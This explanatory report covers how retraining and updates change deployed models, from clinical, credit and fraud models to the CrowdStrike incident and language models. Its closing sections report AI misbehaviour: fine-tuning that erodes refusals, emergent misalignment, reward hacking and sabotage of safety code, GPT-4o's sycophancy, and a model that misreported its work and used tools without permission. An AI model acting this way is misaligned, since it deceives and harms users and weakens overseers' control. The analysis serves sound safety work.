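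The policy that weighs gain against cost is close to Katz's rule. It multiplies the accuracy lost so far by the expected number of cases until the next alarm, and retrains if the result is at least R. With R at 10 or less, it beat Retrain-Alert-Rollback on ten streams. At R = 1,000, it almost stopped retraining on two streams, and its accuracy there fell to 43 and 25 percent. Its estimate of how long the losses would last was too low, and an operator can easily make the same error in a regime shift.

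Retrain-Alert-Rollback reduced needless retraining on the five streams with artificial changes. Before the change, it retrained between an eighth and a third as often as the policy that retrains after every alarm. On one stream, it averaged 2 retrainings per run, compared with 17 for that policy. The underlying real data also drifted, so some of the avoided retrainings may have been useful. At R = 1, Retrain-Alert-Rollback had lower utility than the other policy on four of the five streams.

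The system handled faulty data less well. In a test on a stream of 539,000 cases, with a subtle fault that passed the input checks, it rolled back several challengers but still ended about 26,000 points behind alarm-triggered retraining. The fault lasted until the end of the stream, so a model that had learned from faulty data was never tested on clean data again. In practice, someone would eventually repair the feed, and such a model could then fail.

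Using separate pauses for separate causes improved accuracy in a stream that Sadeghian and colleagues built for this test after an earlier one had failed to produce the situation they needed. In the new stream, a data fault ended 500 cases before a genuine change. In all 30 runs, a uniform pause of 5,000 cases was still blocking retraining when the change came. The system's own pause had ended 146 cases before the change, and its accuracy over the whole stream was 4.5 percentage points higher. If the change had come 200 cases sooner, both versions would have missed it.

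### What a canary release protects

Removing the canary release, and with it the possibility of rollback, raised utility on 11 of the 13 streams at R = 1, lowered it on one and made no difference on another. On a stream of forest-cover data, the system retrained 99 times per run without the canary and 61 times with it, and most of the extra updates evidently helped. This is good evidence that a canary can reduce utility when retraining takes few resources and is usually beneficial, but weak evidence that a hospital or bank can do without one.

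The utility score gives every correct prediction one point, whoever it concerns. Suppose a hospital retrains its sepsis model, and the new version raises 300 fewer false alarms but misses 20 septic patients whom the old version caught. Utility rises by 280. But if one missed patient is as bad as 50 false alarms, the hospital is worse off by the equivalent of 700 false alarms. Sadeghian and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings may change if some errors are more harmful than others. The score also doesn't reflect when errors happen. A thousand errors in one afternoon count the same as a thousand spread over a year, although a hospital may be able to cope only with the second.

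The researchers did record the largest temporary fall in accuracy on each stream. Adding a canary to alarm-triggered retraining made that fall smaller on only 6 of the 13 streams, so the canary gave no clear protection by this measure either. The researchers had also planned a more direct test, which would have scored the incumbent and each challenger on the same 5,000 cases after every retraining. They cancelled it because some retrainings came too close to the end of a stream, and their plan had no rule for those.

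The canary in these experiments also checked only accuracy and signs of faulty data, so it would have promoted the hospital's new sepsis model. Its minimum standard is misleading for rare outcomes too. If one patient in a hundred dies after surgery, a useless model that predicts survival for everyone is right 99 percent of the time. The 600 labelled cases in the second stage are usually enough to detect a difference in accuracy of about 2 to 3 percentage points, but a fault that affects one case in a thousand has a 55 percent chance of not appearing among them.

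A canary can therefore protect only what the operator measures during it. The promotion procedure in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) includes a list of behavioural requirements, sorted by severity. The operator tests a candidate on a fixed set of prompts, then on copies of live requests without showing users the answers, and then on a small share of real traffic. If the candidate breaks a requirement of the highest severity, it goes no further, whatever its average results. The same procedure applies to new hardware and serving software, which can change a model's outputs even if its parameters stay the same.

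### Challengers that must pass several tests

*Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal–Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (Lim, Lee and Bang, 2026) describes an experiment with stricter conditions for promotion. It used recordings from a nuclear test loop in a laboratory, which contains the main components of a pressurised-water reactor. A model predicted the loop's temperatures, pressures and flows ten seconds ahead. The researchers then gave it two recordings from outside its training conditions, one of them made after they had added a device that removes heat in a new way.

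Challenger models trained in the background while the deployed model kept predicting. To replace the deployed model, a challenger had to lower the average error by at least 0.02 without increasing the largest errors, the share of warnings or the share of physically implausible outputs. In some versions of the system, language-model agents diagnosed the errors and suggested which challengers to train, but they could not override these requirements.

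| Version | Average error | Share of predictions above the warning level |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 7.06 | 57% |
| Scheduled training of challengers | 6.96 | 54% |
| Fixed rules, no agents | 6.54 | 46% |
| Five agents reviewing every step | 5.72 | 36% |

The version with five agents promoted challengers 13 times in its six runs. Training challengers on a schedule achieved almost nothing by itself, so it matters which candidates the system trains and when. The results support the claim that this version beat the frozen model, but two recordings with three runs each are too few to rank the versions that update. A challenger that passed the tests was better than the incumbent but could still be inaccurate, since even the best average error was above the warning level of 5.

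Lim and colleagues also checked whether the promoted models had forgotten the original conditions. On the old recordings, the average error had fallen from 2.91 to 1.96. This is reassuring, but the challengers had trained on those recordings, so it is not an independent test. The loop also receives the true values ten seconds after each prediction, an advantage few operators have.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

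A failure in ordinary software is a strong argument for releasing updates in stages. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company sent out a file with new rules for spotting suspicious activity. The file crashed the Windows computers that received it. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, but by then it had disabled millions of devices worldwide, according to The Hacker News (2024).

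CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 pieces of information the rules could refer to and the 20 that the program on customers' computers supplied. This did no harm for months because the tests and every earlier set of rules accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never looked it up. One of the new rules required a particular value, and the program read past the end of its data when it tried to find the item. The software that checked the file before release also assumed 21 items, and it approved the file.

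CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains why the file went to everyone at once. New versions of the program went first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. The rule files skipped these stages because the company needed to respond quickly to new threats. It classed them as configuration data and relied on a stress test from March and four earlier releases that had gone well. None of these had used the 21st item, so they did not show whether a file that used it would work.

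CrowdStrike describes the July update as part of regular operations, meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. Although it was not an emergency, it went out through a channel built for speed, which had fewer checks than the slower one and had become the usual route for routine changes. AI operators are also tempted to make routine changes to system prompts and cut-offs with fewer checks.

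A canary release would very probably have caught this fault, since computers crashed soon after they loaded the file. CrowdStrike has since introduced one for rule files. Each update now goes to successively larger groups, with a waiting period before each step, and customers can decide when and where to install it. When an attack is already spreading, the waiting periods leave customers in the later groups unprotected for longer. A canary release is also much less effective against slow failures. A lender that tried a new model on one percent of its applicants for a week would learn almost nothing about their defaults.

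Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet loaded it but did not repair those that had crashed. It took until July 29, ten days later, for about 99 percent of the Windows installations to come back online. Likewise, restoring an earlier credit model doesn't give loans to the people its replacement rejected.

### Rolling back to a model of a vanished world

CrowdStrike could count on the previous file to work because the computers it ran on had not changed overnight. After a regime shift, however, the previous version of a model is the one whose failures prompted the update. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that in credit, health care and fraud detection, automatic rollback can quietly restore a model with known deficiencies. Their system sends alerts during the pause after a rollback, and they recommend keeping a person involved in such decisions.

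Comparing the two versions does not solve this problem. Suppose validators approved a model with an error rate of 5 percent. After a lockdown begins, its error rate rises to 15 percent, and a hurried replacement has one of 19 percent. Rolling back is better than keeping the replacement, but it restores a model with three times the error rate the validators accepted. The operator may do better to add an overlay, send more cases to people or switch the model off, as Michigan's hospital did with its sepsis alerts.

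Rollback can also become the right choice later, because an old model's performance can recover without an update, as the Munich surgery model's largely did. If operators keep the old version running in the background after replacing it, they can use recent labelled cases to see when it has become the better model again. Otherwise, they have to guess whether the old conditions have returned.

Restoring the model file may not restore the model's old behaviour. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* points out that a model depends on the definitions of its inputs and on the code that prepares them, so an operator may have to roll these back as well. Suppose a bank retrains its loan model in a lockdown and changes the "income" field to include unemployment benefits. If it later restores the old model but keeps the new field, the model will treat temporary benefits as wages and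 underestimate the risk of applicants who have lost their jobs. The bank validated the old model and may have validated the new one, but nobody has tested the old model with the new field.

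## How retraining can change what a predictive model does

When a bank retrains its loan model, it usually keeps the method, the inputs and the stated use, and checks whether the new version predicts recent defaults better than the old one. Even without a bug, a model that passes this check can reject different applicants than the old one did, miss a kind of fraud it used to catch, or send misleading scores to another program. Researchers have measured some of these effects on real records and simulated others, but a few are supported only by arithmetic or reasoning.

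### Rare cases drop out of short windows

After conditions change suddenly, operators want training data from the new conditions only, which is why Instacart cut its training window to ten days. Suppose a payment company handles one million transactions a year, and one in 5,000 involves a particular type of fraud. Twelve months of data contain 200 examples, and ten days contain about five. Roughly one ten-day window in eleven contains two or fewer. A decision tree that requires at least 20 cases in each group can't isolate five frauds, so the retrained model may classify them as ordinary purchases.

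Overall accuracy would not reveal the loss. If the new model misses every fraud of this type, its accuracy falls by only 0.02 percentage points, and the gains from learning new shopping habits would easily hide that drop. A separate test set doesn't help if it comes from the same ten days, because a test set made from a fifth of that data would contain about one such fraud. To detect the loss, the company would have to keep a file of old examples and run every new version on it.

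The company could also add the 200 old frauds to the training data. They would then make up one case in 138, and the model would overestimate the chance of this fraud about 36-fold unless the company corrected the odds, as it would for a prior probability shift. A harder problem is that nearly all the frauds would date from before the lockdown and all the honest purchases from after it, so the model might learn to flag anyone who still shops the way people did in 2019.

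Although the counts are certain, the harm to fraud detection is not, because a model may still catch a rare fraud that resembles a common one. Short windows also help a model adapt quickly. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study of a Boston hospital that replaced its records system in 2008, where refitting on the previous year alone worked best because it adapted fastest.

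### The label changes its meaning

A model learns to predict what staff recorded, and those records depend partly on what staff suspected. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined how far this explains the apparent accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses antibiotics as an input. They used its scores from 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of these stays, and in 85 percent of those, staff had already ordered a test or treatment that suggests sepsis when the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then excluded scores produced too late to give staff new information.

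| Scores counted | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Septic patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Until the first order that suggested suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model ranked patients no better than chance before clinicians had acted on any suspicion. Co-author Jenna Wiens suspects that some of its data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

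The Epic model's reliance on clinicians' suspicion explains only part of its fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47, because less is also known about a patient early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. By this rough comparison, about three fifths of the Epic model's fall came from predicting earlier, and the rest from losing the clinicians' orders. The study covers one hospital, and doctors still disagree about how to define sepsis.

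The study shows that a model's inputs can reflect clinicians' judgement. The label can reflect it too, although the study did not retrain the model, so the effect on a retrained model is plausible but not demonstrated. Part of the study's definition of sepsis comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose criteria count an infection only if staff took a blood culture and gave antibiotics. Suppose 5 percent of patients have sepsis, and staff test 80 percent of those with sepsis in normal times but only 50 percent when the hospital is overwhelmed. The recorded rate falls from 4 percent to 2.5 percent, although just as many people are ill. If staff mainly stop testing patients without a fever, a model retrained on these records will learn that such patients rarely have sepsis.

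A held-out test set would not reveal this, because its labels leave out the same patients. The retrained model could even get a higher AUROC than the old one by predicting more accurately whom staff will test. To find the problem, a hospital can track how many patients it tests and have clinicians review the charts of a random sample, including untested patients. It can also repeat the Michigan analysis and count only the scores from before the first order.

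### The model's past actions shape its training data

Once people act on a model's predictions, their actions affect the outcomes that the next version learns from. Adam and colleagues simulated an extreme case with the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10 percent of whom died. In their scenario, doctors who trust the model give only palliative care to a patient predicted to die. If the patient would have survived with treatment, the patient dies without it, the prediction is recorded as correct, and the next version trains on that record.

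In a group of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would die even with treatment, the model might flag 70 of those 100. At the simulation's initial false positive rate of 20 percent, it would also flag 180 of the 900 who would have survived. If doctors trusted it completely, all 250 flagged patients would die. Live monitoring would then show every warning as correct, even though only 28 percent of the flagged patients would have died with treatment.

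After each update, Adam and colleagues reset the cut-off to keep the false positive rate at 20 percent on the recorded data. When they tested a simple linear model on patients with correct labels, the actual false positive rate kept rising. The AUROC stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in much the same order. Retraining on the past year alone was the best choice after the 2008 records change, but among the worst once feedback was present. In a test of another type of model, a version trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated did much worse than one updated with correct labels, but better than one updated with feedback present.

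Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. In the example, the death rate would rise from 10 to 28 percent, which a hospital would notice. Doctors who relied less on the model slowed the rise in false positives. If they followed only one wrong warning in ten, there would be 18 extra deaths among the 1,000 patients, which is much easier to overlook. In a second study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) again warn that updates can amplify errors unless developers work to prevent it.

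When a model helps patients, retraining it can produce a new model that underestimates their risk. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, show that if a score already guides treatment, a new score fitted to the resulting data will be miscalibrated when it replaces the old one. Suppose a group of patients has a 30 percent risk of a complication, the old model flags them, and extra care halves the risk. The new model then estimates their risk at 15 percent. If the hospital only flags patients above 20 percent, this group no longer gets the extra care, and its risk returns to 30 percent. The new model would still pass a calibration check before release, because 15 percent of the group did have the complication while the old model was in use.

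Michigan Medicine's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation with a similar result, in which models changed care and so undermined the assumptions behind their own training, often for the worse. The evidence on feedback therefore comes from theory and simulation, and doesn't show how strong the effect is in a working hospital.

The cleanest remedy is a hold-out set, a group of patients whose doctors don't see the score. Their outcomes show what happens without the model's influence, but these patients also miss any benefit the model brings. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses whether that is acceptable. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, dropping every new case that the model had flagged worked nearly as well as removing exactly the false labels.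 But after a sudden change in conditions, the flagged cases may be the most important ones to retrain on.

### Equal accuracy can hide different errors across groups

The longest record of how updates affect different groups comes from US veterans' hospitals. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on 2013 operations to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then followed two copies of each model through 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. They left one copy unchanged and recalibrated the other whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from the observed rates.

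The updates affected the accuracy gap between women and men differently in each model. They returned the gap to about its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for mortality, and made no difference to it for pneumonia. The pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updating it improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened between them.

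The gap between groups can shrink because a model gets worse for one of them. Without updates, the same model's calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women, so the two became more alike. The updates helped men more, and in later years the calibration gap was wider with updates than without. Men had 91 percent of the operations, so a model fitted to all patients mostly reflects the data from men. Davis and colleagues describe their study as exploratory, and all twelve updates were recalibrations. A full refit can also change the order in which a model ranks patients, so it could plausibly affect groups more. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, 2026) found that repeated retraining on the same inputs changed predictions more for some social groups than for others.

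Evidence from lending is more limited. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found that gaps between racial groups varied from year to year even though the model design stayed the same, and that they were widest in a simulated recession. Recalibrating the model by group narrowed the difference in approval rates by an average of 2.6 percentage points but left the AUROC unchanged, so an operator who monitored only the AUROC would have missed both the gap and the improvement.

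Measuring the gaps directly is better, but small samples can mislead. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, explain that chance inflates the measured size of a gap, because a gap can't be smaller than zero. In their example, the old model catches 50 percent of true cases in both groups, and the new one catches 50 percent in one group and 55 in the other, so the gap has grown by 5 points. With 500 cases from the smaller group and 2,000 from the larger, an audit will on average find a 2-point gap in the old model, where none exists, and growth of only about 3 points. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove this error.

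Ceross and Zhu also ran 2,000 simulated audits and computed the margin of error in two standard ways from the same data. One method gave 78 correct conclusions and 3 wrong ones. The other gave 376 correct and 43 wrong, and 13 of the wrong ones were that a gap had shrunk when it had not. An organisation that prefers audits with clear answers would choose the second method and be falsely reassured more often.

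In an example with US census data, regular updates to models that predicted employment changed the gap between the false positive rates for Black and White people. The gap shrank by 0.7 points when every record counted equally, but grew by 0.5 points when each record counted for the number of people it represents. The false positive rate for Black people rose under both methods. An audit therefore has to report each group's error rates as well as the gap between them.

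### A fixed cut-off on a new scale

After an update, the same score can correspond to a different level of risk. Suppose a sepsis model overestimates every risk by a factor of two, and a hospital alerts staff when the predicted risk reaches 6 percent, which is a true risk of 3 percent. If the hospital recalibrates the model and leaves the cut-off at 6 percent, patients with a true risk between 3 and 6 percent stop setting off alerts, even though nobody decided to exclude them.

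Something like this probably happened to the readmission model that Davis and colleagues studied. Readmissions fell from 9.3 percent of operations in 2013 to 7.3 percent in 2023. The copy without updates became less accurate overall but caught a growing share of the patients who were readmitted, as expected if its scores were increasingly too high for the 8.8 percent cut-off. Recalibrating the model six times restored its accuracy but reduced the share of readmissions it caught to below the original 69 percent.

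Recalibration can change which patients get an alert, but the AUROC can't reveal this because recalibration normally keeps the ranking of patients. A calibration check would show an improvement. To find the change, the operator has to apply the cut-off to both versions' scores for the same patients and look at who gains or loses an alert.

Adding new inputs to a model can also move people across a cut-off, including people for whom the new input is missing. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated such an update with the records of 78,475 emergency visits. The model predicted, three hours after arrival, whether a patient would be admitted to hospital. The update added laboratory results, which 83 percent of patients had by then. They compared the updated model with one retrained on the old inputs alone, and each version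 flagged the riskiest 20 percent of visits.

| Version | AUROC | Admitted patients flagged | Admitted patients without lab results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the old inputs | 0.767 | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Updated with lab results | 0.802 | 38.4% | 4.2% |
| Same update, separate cut-offs | 0.802 | 38.1% | 18.7% |

The updated model performed better overall and almost stopped flagging patients who had not been tested yet. With a fixed risk cut-off, it flagged more visits than the retrained model (23.2 percent against 20.0) but only 5.8 percent of admitted patients without lab results. At a second hospital, where the researchers had recorded their prediction in advance, the updated model flagged 4.9 percent of such patients, compared with 22.6 percent after plain retraining.

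Most of the loss came from adding an input that showed whether a patient had any lab results. Doctors test sicker patients first, so the model learned that an untested patient is probably at lower risk, which is true on average. Its predictions for untested patients were closer to their actual admission rate than the retrained model's, so a calibration check would have shown an improvement. But it was no better at distinguishing which untested patients would be admitted.

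The updated model learned from the hospital's testing habits as well as from the test results. If a laboratory falls behind in an epidemic, more sick people will have no results after three hours, and the model will still treat missing results as a good sign. Siddappa and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from how the model works.

The separate cut-offs in the table give untested patients the same share of alerts they had after plain retraining. This restored their alerts while barely reducing the total, but it did not restore them equally for everyone. At the first hospital, the list included 11.7 percent of admitted Black patients without lab results, compared with 14.2 percent after plain retraining.

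### Models downstream receive inputs nobody tested them on

Sometimes the people affected by an update are patients of a different model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank on regulation, describes a hypothetical hospital that uses four systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates, before surgery, the risk of death or serious complications.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
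- System C watches for deterioration on the ward. It alerts staff sooner for patients in System A's high-risk class and later for those in its low-risk class, to limit false alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from System C's estimates.

The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. Suppose the high-risk class begins at 10 percent, and the update lowers a 78-year-old woman's estimated risk from 12 percent to 8 percent. System B now treats her less cautiously during the operation. System C waits for a larger change in her vital signs before it alerts a nurse, and System D may act on an estimate that has become less reliable.

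The 8 percent figure may well be closer to the truth, but System C's developers tuned its thresholds when "low-risk" described a different set of patients. Each vendor's own tests would miss this problem because System A has improved and the other three systems haven't changed. The hospital could find it by running the same past patients through the whole chain with each version of System A and comparing the final alerts and bed decisions.

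CERRE presents this as an illustration, not an incident. The evidence is better that models change while other software relies on them. *How Did the Model Change?* (Chen, 2022) examined 36 applications of commercial prediction services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others, and found significant shifts in 12 of them between 2020 and 2021. Some became more accurate and others less accurate. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* warns that updates to such services can cause unexpected errors in the programs that call them, and that developers usually judge an update only by its average performance in isolation. Neither paper measured harm to patients in a chain of clinical systems.

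### A model left alone also changes in effect

A model left unchanged also treats people differently once the people change. In spring 2020, the share of hospital patients that a sepsis model flagged each day rose from 9 percent to 21 percent, though neither the model nor its threshold had changed. In the veterans' hospitals, the accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three models that were never updated. CERRE's hospital has the same problem if System A stays fixed while its patients grow older and sicker, because Systems B and C then also receive scores outside the range their developers tested.

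Old training data also have gaps. If a new type of fraud appears in the first week of a lockdown, the old data contain no examples of it, so adding even five to the training data is an improvement.

An operator should therefore compare a retrained model with the old one on current cases, rather than with the old one's original validation results. In the emergency-department study's test set of about 23,600 visits, the updated model stopped flagging roughly 130 admitted patients without lab results and started flagging about 390 more who had them. Rejecting the update would have prevented the losses in the first group but given up the gains in the second. Using separate cut-offs for the two groups kept most of the benefit for both.

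## How updates weaken safeguards in language models

A language model learns its refusals much as it learns its skills. Developers first train it to predict text, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then train it on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. In this second stage, it learns to decline requests for help with a weapon, but also to format tables and fix bugs. The refusals and skills are stored in the same weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, so any training that changes the weights can change the refusals too. A bank doesn't have this problem when it refits a loan model, because its rule about borderline applications is separate from the model.

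Most products also have safeguards outside the weights, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. Retraining leaves these in place, which can make it harder to notice that the model itself has stopped refusing.

### How training on one task changes another

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Each step moves the weights θ slightly in the direction that most reduces L, the model's error on those examples:

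new θ = old θ − η × ∇L

Here η is the step size, and the gradient ∇L lists how quickly the error changes with each weight. Let r be the log-odds that the model refuses a particular harmful request. To a first approximation, one step changes r as follows:

change in r ≈ −η × (∇L · ∇r)

The product in brackets is zero if the new task and the refusal depend on different weights, or if the effects cancel out. If it is positive, the step that improves the new task also makes a refusal less likely. L measures only the new task, so training does not correct for this unless the developer adds examples of refusals.

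Small effects add up over the many steps of an update. Suppose a model refuses a request 99 percent of the time, and each step lowers the log-odds of refusal by 0.004. The model would still refuse 93 percent of the time after 500 steps, but only 64 percent after 1,000. A developer who tested it halfway through would have seen little cause for concern.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

The best-known early evidence that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small chat version of Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and measured the share of answers that a third model gave its highest harmfulness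 rating. That share rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the damage but did not fully prevent it.

Newer models have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes fine-tuning two open models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, on school maths word problems. Both became substantially less safe, though less so than after training on harmful data. The fine-tuning used LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Limiting an update to a small correction therefore does not guarantee that the model will still refuse harmful requests.

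Researchers disagree about the cause. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists three earlier explanations, which correspond roughly to parts of the formula above:

- A few unusual training examples do most of the damage, because their gradients conflict with refusal.
- The developer trains too aggressively, for example with too large a step size.
- The error surface is curved, so training that starts out harmless for refusals may not remain so. The first-order formula leaves this out.

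*When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that fine-tuning disrupts a routing mechanism, near the model's output, that produces refusals. This would help explain why developers can often restore lost refusals. If the model still recognises a harmful request and has lost only the link between recognising it and refusing, it has less to relearn.

The explanations suggest different remedies, and more than one explanation may be right. If a few examples cause the damage, the developer can look for them and leave them out. If training is too aggressive, gentler settings should help. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) reduced unsafe answers after fine-tuning from 16 percent to about 5 percent by choosing better settings, without making the model less useful. *RefusalGuard* instead is designed to preserve the internal structure that refusals depend on. In its maths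 experiment, it kept models much safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, while keeping them competitive at maths.

These experiments show that training on harmless data can be enough to weaken refusals. They are a poor guide to how much a commercial update weakens refusals, because the researchers used mostly small models and trained them on one task, without the safety training that a large company would normally include.

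Commercial developers also deliberately change what their models refuse. A model that won't explain how to kill a computer process is annoying, so developers train models to answer harmless questions like this one. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when this training also makes models more likely to answer harmful requests. The risk is plausible because a model may learn to refuse less in general, rather than only on harmless questions.

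### Emergent misalignment

Developers at least know to test for weaker refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a broader change. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including some that praised AI ruling over people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same set.

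In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was equally flawed, but the broad misalignment did not appear, so the content of the code was not enough to cause it. This suggests that the misaligned model learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive its user, and applied it elsewhere. That model also still refused most harmful requests, so a developer who tested only refusals would probably have missed the problem.

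Betley and colleagues wrote their training set for the experiment, and few companies would train a product on such data by mistake. A more realistic cause is *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to get a high score in training without doing the task, for example by making a broken program's tests pass. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic chose coding exercises with known loopholes from those the company had used to train real models, and gave a model information about how to exploit them. When the model began to cheat, it also did worse on tests of other kinds of misconduct. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12 percent of the time.

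Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in chat, but the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. A developer could easily conclude from chat tests that the training had fixed the problem. The experiment made cheating more likely, so 12 percent is not an estimate for released products. But a developer who builds new training exercises in a hurry can unknowingly leave loopholes in them.

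The misbehaviour in both studies can be reversed or limited. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) restored good behaviour in affected models with a few hundred harmless examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented most of the spread by telling the model during training that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable in that setting, a result consistent with the security-class control. These remedies require someone to notice or anticipate the problem.

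### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented failed update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI linked this behaviour to risks such as harm to mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025).

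The April update to GPT-4o was routine. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each major update, the company tests many small changes separately, then combines them and evaluates the result. The April update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

In the final stage of training, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them on matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably added to the sycophancy because people sometimes prefer agreeable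 answers.

This can happen even if nobody changes the main signal. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can answer candidly or flatter the user.

| Answer | Main signal | User feedback | Total if feedback has weight 0.25 | Total if feedback has weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.30 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.50 |

The main signal always scores the candid answer higher. But when the weight on feedback is above 0.5, the flattering answer gets the higher total, and training pushes the model towards it. OpenAI's account does not give the actual weights. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have contributed in combination.

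OpenAI checked the update in four ways before release. Results from its standard tests of skills and behaviour looked generally good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, which the update did not obviously affect. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also tested it by hand, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. This hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process included no test for sycophancy.

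OpenAI released the update because users in the trial responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was weak evidence because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of feedback the update had trained the model to attract. A model that had learned to please people was likely to do well whether or not its advice was good. OpenAI also admits in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may like being told to quit a job, then regret quitting a month later, after the trial has ended.

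OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users had no reason to suspect that the model's praise had become less reliable.

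OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception, hallucination or personality, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trial looked good. Until then it had used its tests of deception and hallucination mostly to track progress.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a different kind of regression before release. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had released on September 3. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI expected the new model to be a major improvement, especially at tasks done without human help.

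Most public information about GPT-6.1 Astra comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report that drew on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Pearl (2026) summarises the report in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. The model was less "lazy" (less likely to give up on a task) than before, but it had become worse in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes used external tools and services even when this might be unsafe. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations covering these behaviours.

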